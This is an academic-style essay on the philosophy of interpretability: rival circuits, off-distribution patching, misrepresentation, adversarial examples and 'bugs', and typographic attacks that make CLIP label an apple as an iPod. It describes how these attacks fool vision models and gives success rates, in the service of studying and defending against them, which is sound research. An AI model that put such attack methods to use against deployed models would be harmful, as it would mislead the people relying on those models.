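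Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this. In the example with two copies of the input, A alone and B alone both reproduce the output, and they are the same size. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that further interventions can rule out both. Switching off A changes nothing in the full network, but it turns off the output in the circuit that contains only A. Only the circuit with both units behaves like the full network in every such test. So some rival circuits remain only because researchers ran too few tests. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 159 mappings had already passed intervention tests.

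Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is one ideal explanation of a network, which matches its internal steps as well as its outputs. Williams and colleagues' pluralism works well when explanations concern different levels or purposes, but it's less helpful here because Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for explanations that conflict at the same level. "A or B" and "A and B" can't both be the content of one unit, unless that content depends on what we want to use the unit for.

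Large language models may be less ambiguous than tiny networks, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), choosing different but equivalent examples of a concept can lead to a substantially different circuit. The paper proposes a method with stability guarantees.

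The size of a circuit's components also affects what content the circuit can give them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components stayed much the same across inputs, but mostly because unrelated tasks used the same components. A circuit that turns up for every task can't give its components a very specific content. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also varied from one input to another, and a circuit that changes with every input can't give its components a stable content.

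Different circuits might still carry out the same computation, like two copies of a program stored in different places. This would threaten claims about content less, since different vehicles would play the same roles. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions earlier work that found this pattern, but when it varied seven reasonable choices in its own analysis, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

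### States that the network never produces by itself

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching often creates states unlike any the network produces in normal use.

Suppose a network's normal states all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. In the network that adds numbers using circles, combining one number's cosine with another's sine could likewise produce a point that matches no number. Grant and colleagues proved that, for almost any shape of the normal range, patching single coordinates will eventually produce a state outside it. They also found measurable differences between normal and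 altered states with three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search.

Sometimes this is harmless. If the next layer uses only the difference between two activations, adding 3 to both has no effect. But the layer might also have a unit that computes max(0, *a* − 10), where *a* is an activation that normally stays between 0 and 5, so the unit normally outputs 0. If a researcher multiplies an activation of 2 by 15, *a* becomes 30 and the unit outputs 20. If this pushes the network's output towards the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never normally uses. The unit could also change the network's behavior in untested situations.

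Grant and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues for interventions that multiply feature values by as much as 15. This is a reason to trust a swap less when it needs a larger multiplier, though it doesn't show that the Texas experiment went wrong. Someone who only wants to steer a model may not care if the intervention works by putting the model in an unusual state, but this should matter a great deal to someone who claims that a state represents Texas when Claude answers ordinary questions.

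Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by modifying distributed alignment search, adding a penalty to keep altered states close to normal ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty reduced the differences between altered and normal states without making the interventions less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a modified penalty also helped interventions work on new kinds of input. Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. Staying close to normal states makes an intervention less likely to activate a dormant route, but doesn't rule this out.

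### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, approach the problem of rival explanations differently, by asking whether two networks work in the same way without first specifying how they work. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva create variants of each network by changing parts that seem irrelevant to the task. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble the original's more than the other network's do. If the two networks work in the same way, this should be true only about half the time. If they work differently, it should nearly always be true. The checks run in both directions, and if *s* is the number of times the variant is closer in *n* rounds, the score is

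1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each of the two checks per round comes out true half the time, *s*/*n* is 1 and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0.

The researchers first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The networks checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting networks. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 with each other, Pythia models averaged 0.92 with each other, and pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and a different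 one in Pythia models.

The method could save a lot of work, since an explanation of a small model might also apply to a large one. For language models, though, it relies on earlier circuit analysis to identify the irrelevant parts, so mistakes in that analysis could affect the score. It also compares how networks compute, which isn't enough to determine what their states represent. For example, the wolf classifier and its snow-finding twin have the same weights, so they should get a score close to 1.

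## Evidence from errors and adversarial inputs

The wolf classifier and the snow detector do exactly the same calculations, but only the wolf classifier gets pictures wrong. An answer can be wrong only by some standard. On socio-normative accounts, this standard comes from people, and on naturalistic accounts, it comes from facts about the network, such as its training. Deflationists think they can explain the network's behaviour without such a standard.

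### A cow at night

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen imagine a network whose direction for horses also activates on a picture of a cow at night. A person would say that the network mistook the cow for a horse. But most interpretability methods look for a direction that is active exactly when a horse is present, and this one is also active for the cow. A researcher who relies on such a method may conclude that the direction represents a mixture of unrelated things, when it represents horses and sometimes activates by mistake.

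This is the disjunction problem again, since "horse, or cow at night" fits the direction's activity better than "horse" does. A correlation can show that the direction was active when there was a cow, but not that this was an error.

Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at both what the direction does now and what training optimised it for. Wentworth isn't sure this is the right solution, but thinks it at least allows for error. One reader shared Fodor's worry about mistakes that never came up during training, and proposed looking at *future* selection instead. A response would then be an error if later corrections would remove it. Another reader preferred to look at what the network goes on to predict. If it predicts that turning on a light will reveal a horse, and the light reveals a cow, it was wrong in the ordinary sense.

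A third reader pointed out that an apparent error may come from the interpretability method. A sparse autoencoder might find a "cat" direction that is also active for raccoons, even though the network's own way of detecting cats is never fooled by them. Later layers might also correct the confusion. Researchers therefore need to show that the network acts on an error before they attribute it to the network.

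### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network answer wrongly. The change can be too small for people to notice, yet the network may confidently call a dog a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these examples exploit patterns that help to classify normal pictures. Researchers had often treated them as quirks of the networks or of limited training data.

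They use "feature" for a function *f* that gives each picture *x* a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. Let *y* be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if the average of

y f(x)

is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker may add the most damaging change δ from an allowed range of small changes, which turns *f*(*x*) into *f*(*x* + δ).

Suppose ear shape scores 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and so does some faint texture. Both features predict the label perfectly, so ordinary training doesn't favor either one. But if an invisible change to a dog's image can lower its ear score only to 0.9 but can turn its texture score to −1, then only ear shape is robust.

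Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn from such textures. For each training picture, they picked a new class, altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the altered pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal ones with the correct labels.

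| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 (%) | Correct on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with the same new class for every picture of a given class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned from visible shapes would get nearly everything wrong. If every training image that looks like a dog is labelled "cat", such a network would call normal dogs cats. These networks must have learned a great deal from patterns that people can't see.

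Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse. They built a training set containing mainly the features used by a network that was hard to fool, and a network trained on this set in the ordinary way was also harder to fool. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their new network got 42.2 per cent of pictures right under a weak attack, compared with 3.7 per cent for an ordinary network. Under a stronger attack, the new network got only 2 per cent right.

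Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which changes count as small. This seems right about the hidden states. If an attacker adds a texture typical of cats to a picture of a dog, a hidden state that responds to the texture is responding to something in the image. But the answer "cat" is still wrong if the question was which animal the picture shows. The snow unit had the same problem, although people have a word for snow and may have none for the texture.

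It's less clear how foreign these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test, that a real feature should be useful beyond the kind of classification task that Ilyas and colleagues studied. A pattern that fails this test would be less general, but a network could still have learned to respond to it.

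### Errors that belong to one network

Some adversarial examples don't use patterns from the data. Crawford and colleagues, who call these adversarial bugs, made them by searching for changes that fooled one network but not others with the same design and training but different random starting weights. They then repeated the relabelling experiment. New networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent of normal CIFAR-10 pictures right, which is lower than in the original experiment but well above chance. Networks trained on bugs got 11.3 and 7.8 per cent right, which is about chance.

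Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured ordinary adversarial examples, the attacked network still output the attacker's answer 95.1 per cent of the time. For bugs, it did so only 3.9 per cent of the time and usually returned to the correct answer.

These results separate two cases that look the same to a person. In one, an attacker adds a real texture, which the network detects as it was trained to. In the other, the attacker exploits a bug that produces the same response without the texture. If a hidden state's content depends on the pattern that training rewarded it for detecting, then a bug makes the hidden state wrong as well as the answer. This is probably the best evidence so far that a network can fail by a standard other than people's names for things. But Crawford and colleagues expect most cases to fall on a spectrum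 between the two, and they found that weak attacks relied on bugs much more than strong ones did.

### Stand-ins for concepts

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) offers a way to describe networks that succeed by using the wrong property, or one that nobody has named. Boge sets a fairly low bar for concepts, requiring stable representations that experience can revise and that combine with others, as when a dog treats the same neighbour sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. He doubts that current networks meet even this standard, partly because of the kinds of mistakes they make. He thinks they instead have "functional concept proxies", parts of a network that give it abilities like those concepts give people, but that fail in some circumstances in ways that show they are only stand-ins.

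The snow unit is a stand-in for "wolf" in roughly this sense. It's also an example of what machine-learning researchers call the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A scientific network might succeed because it tracks a real and general property that no human has a concept of. People would then have accurate predictions without understanding them, and might have no way to learn from the network what the property is.

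The invisible textures helped with new pictures, but these came from the same collections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the textures would help elsewhere. Whether they would matters for deciding if the network or people are wrong when they disagree. Suppose a network marks a scan as diseased, every doctor calls it healthy, and the patient falls ill a month later. The doctors' labels were wrong, even though doctors supplied the standard for training. A socio-normative account can allow for this only if the standard is what doctors *ought* to say rather than what they do say.

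In *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue instead that a state can be wrong only if the system itself can, at least in principle, discover the error. In their view, a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old makes no mistake from its own perspective, because it learned to detect wrinkles and there were wrinkles. By contrast, someone who takes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty, and drops the idea if they don't. They simulated a small circuit that detects errors in this way, with units that signal when an expected property is missing or an unexpected one appears.

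They reject standards based on selection history because the past isn't available to the system and so can't affect what it does now. This repeats the idle argument but adds a naturalistic solution, which makes error depend on the system's present abilities. A drawback is that, on this solution, an ordinary classifier represents nothing, because it labels a picture and never checks the label.

### The apple and the iPod

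CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, makes a more familiar kind of mistake. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes another that responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

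This makes CLIP easy to fool with handwritten words. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. To measure how often such typographic attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 photographs. "Trash" produced the label "waste container" 95.4 per cent of the time, "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2 per cent, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" 36.4 per cent.

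The "iPod" response may not misrepresent the apple. Goh and colleagues think of these units as something like topic detectors, and a picture of an apple with "iPod" written on it does have something to do with iPods. On that reading, the unit responds correctly, and the classifier makes the mistake later, when it treats the topic as the object. Goh and colleagues also compare the attack to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of another colour. The written word affects people's responses, but nobody thinks they believe the ink is that other colour.

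Reading labels is also often useful. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures. When the names were correct, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 per cent. If captions in the training data often matched the words in the pictures, then training rewarded CLIP for reading those words, the same habit that leads it to classify an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod.

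Whether relying on text in a picture causes an error depends on the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a vision model that takes an instruction along with a picture. When pictures had misleading words on them, baseline models named the object correctly only 48.31 per cent of the time. Adding the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" raised the new model's accuracy. The paper also reports a reading task with such pictures, where the correct answer was the written word, so a model that named the object instead would score zero.

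Researchers can also intervene on the states involved. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) used linear probes to look for the layers that process written words. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identified components of CLIP that mainly encode such words, and found that simple interventions on them made object recognition much more resistant to the attack. This comes close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, since changing a state corrects the answer. But the correction only shows which state led to the error, and that state may have represented the word on the note accurately.

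### Newer models

The 2021 attack works much less well on some later systems. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words and asked models to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 models that match pictures with text, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the words visible than with them covered. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 97.8 to 36.6 per cent. GPT-4o, which combines vision with a large language model, fell only from 99.5 to 96.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3 to 91.1.

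Newer models still make mistakes that people don't. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which thin, sharp outlines spell one text and soft shading spells another in the same place. Ten people read both texts in an average of 96 per cent of the images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the sharp text but never got more than 1 per cent of the shaded texts right, even when the prompt explained how to look for them. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded text at least 93.7 per cent of the time.

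The models also failed in different ways. With the detailed prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always reported only one text, so it left something out. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always reported two, although the prompt told it not to guess. Most of the second texts the models reported were unrelated to the real one, but a few contained some correct letters, which suggests that the shading sometimes affects the models' internal states. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether a model formed an accurate internal state about the shading that later steps ignored, or formed no such state.

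### What each account counts as the error

| Case | Socio-normative | Naturalistic | Deflationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow at night activates the "horse" direction | The response, if people ought to read it as "horse" | The response, if training gave the direction the job of detecting horses | None in the mechanism; "horse" is a gloss that fits most cases |
| An attacker adds a cat texture to a dog, and the network answers "cat" | The answer, because people rightly call the animal a dog | The answer; also the hidden state, if its job is to indicate cats and not the texture | An unwanted answer, which the texture explains |
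| A bug produces the answer "cat" without the texture | The answer, for the same reason | The answer and the hidden state, on either view of the state's job | An unwanted answer, which a peculiarity of the weights explains |
| An apple with a note becomes an "iPod" | The answer, if the question was about the object | The answer, if the task is to name objects; the hidden state may be right about the topic | An answer that doesn't suit the user's purpose |
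| A model misses or invents a shaded text | Leaving out or making up what the prompt asked for | The same, if training rewarded accurate reading; perhaps a hidden state too | A poor transcription, which the dominance of sharp lines explains |

The accounts all predict the same answers from these networks. The naturalistic account does draw attention to training history, which matters. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same architecture but different training data, and their accuracy on pictures with misleading notes ranged from 68.4 to 91.8 per cent. But a deflationist expects this too, since different data produce different weights. The accounts would differ only over two networks with the same weights and different histories, and those networks would give the same answers.

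The condition that Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose is easier to test, because it concerns what a system does next. Suppose a model calls the apple an iPod and someone asks what they would find if they cut it open. If the model describes a battery, the mistake affects more than the label, and "it takes this to be an iPod" predicts answers that a list of what triggers the word "iPod" would not. If it describes juice and seeds, only the naming went wrong. A model that then withdrew the word "iPod" would also have detected its own error. Deflationists could accept either result, but they would need to explain these further responses too.

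A socio-normative account predicts how people will behave. If developers regard typographic mistakes as errors, they will probably try to train them away, but they may leave a response alone if they think the model read the text correctly. Once they retrain the model, their judgement becomes part of its training history, and a naturalist can cite that correction as what makes the old response wrong.
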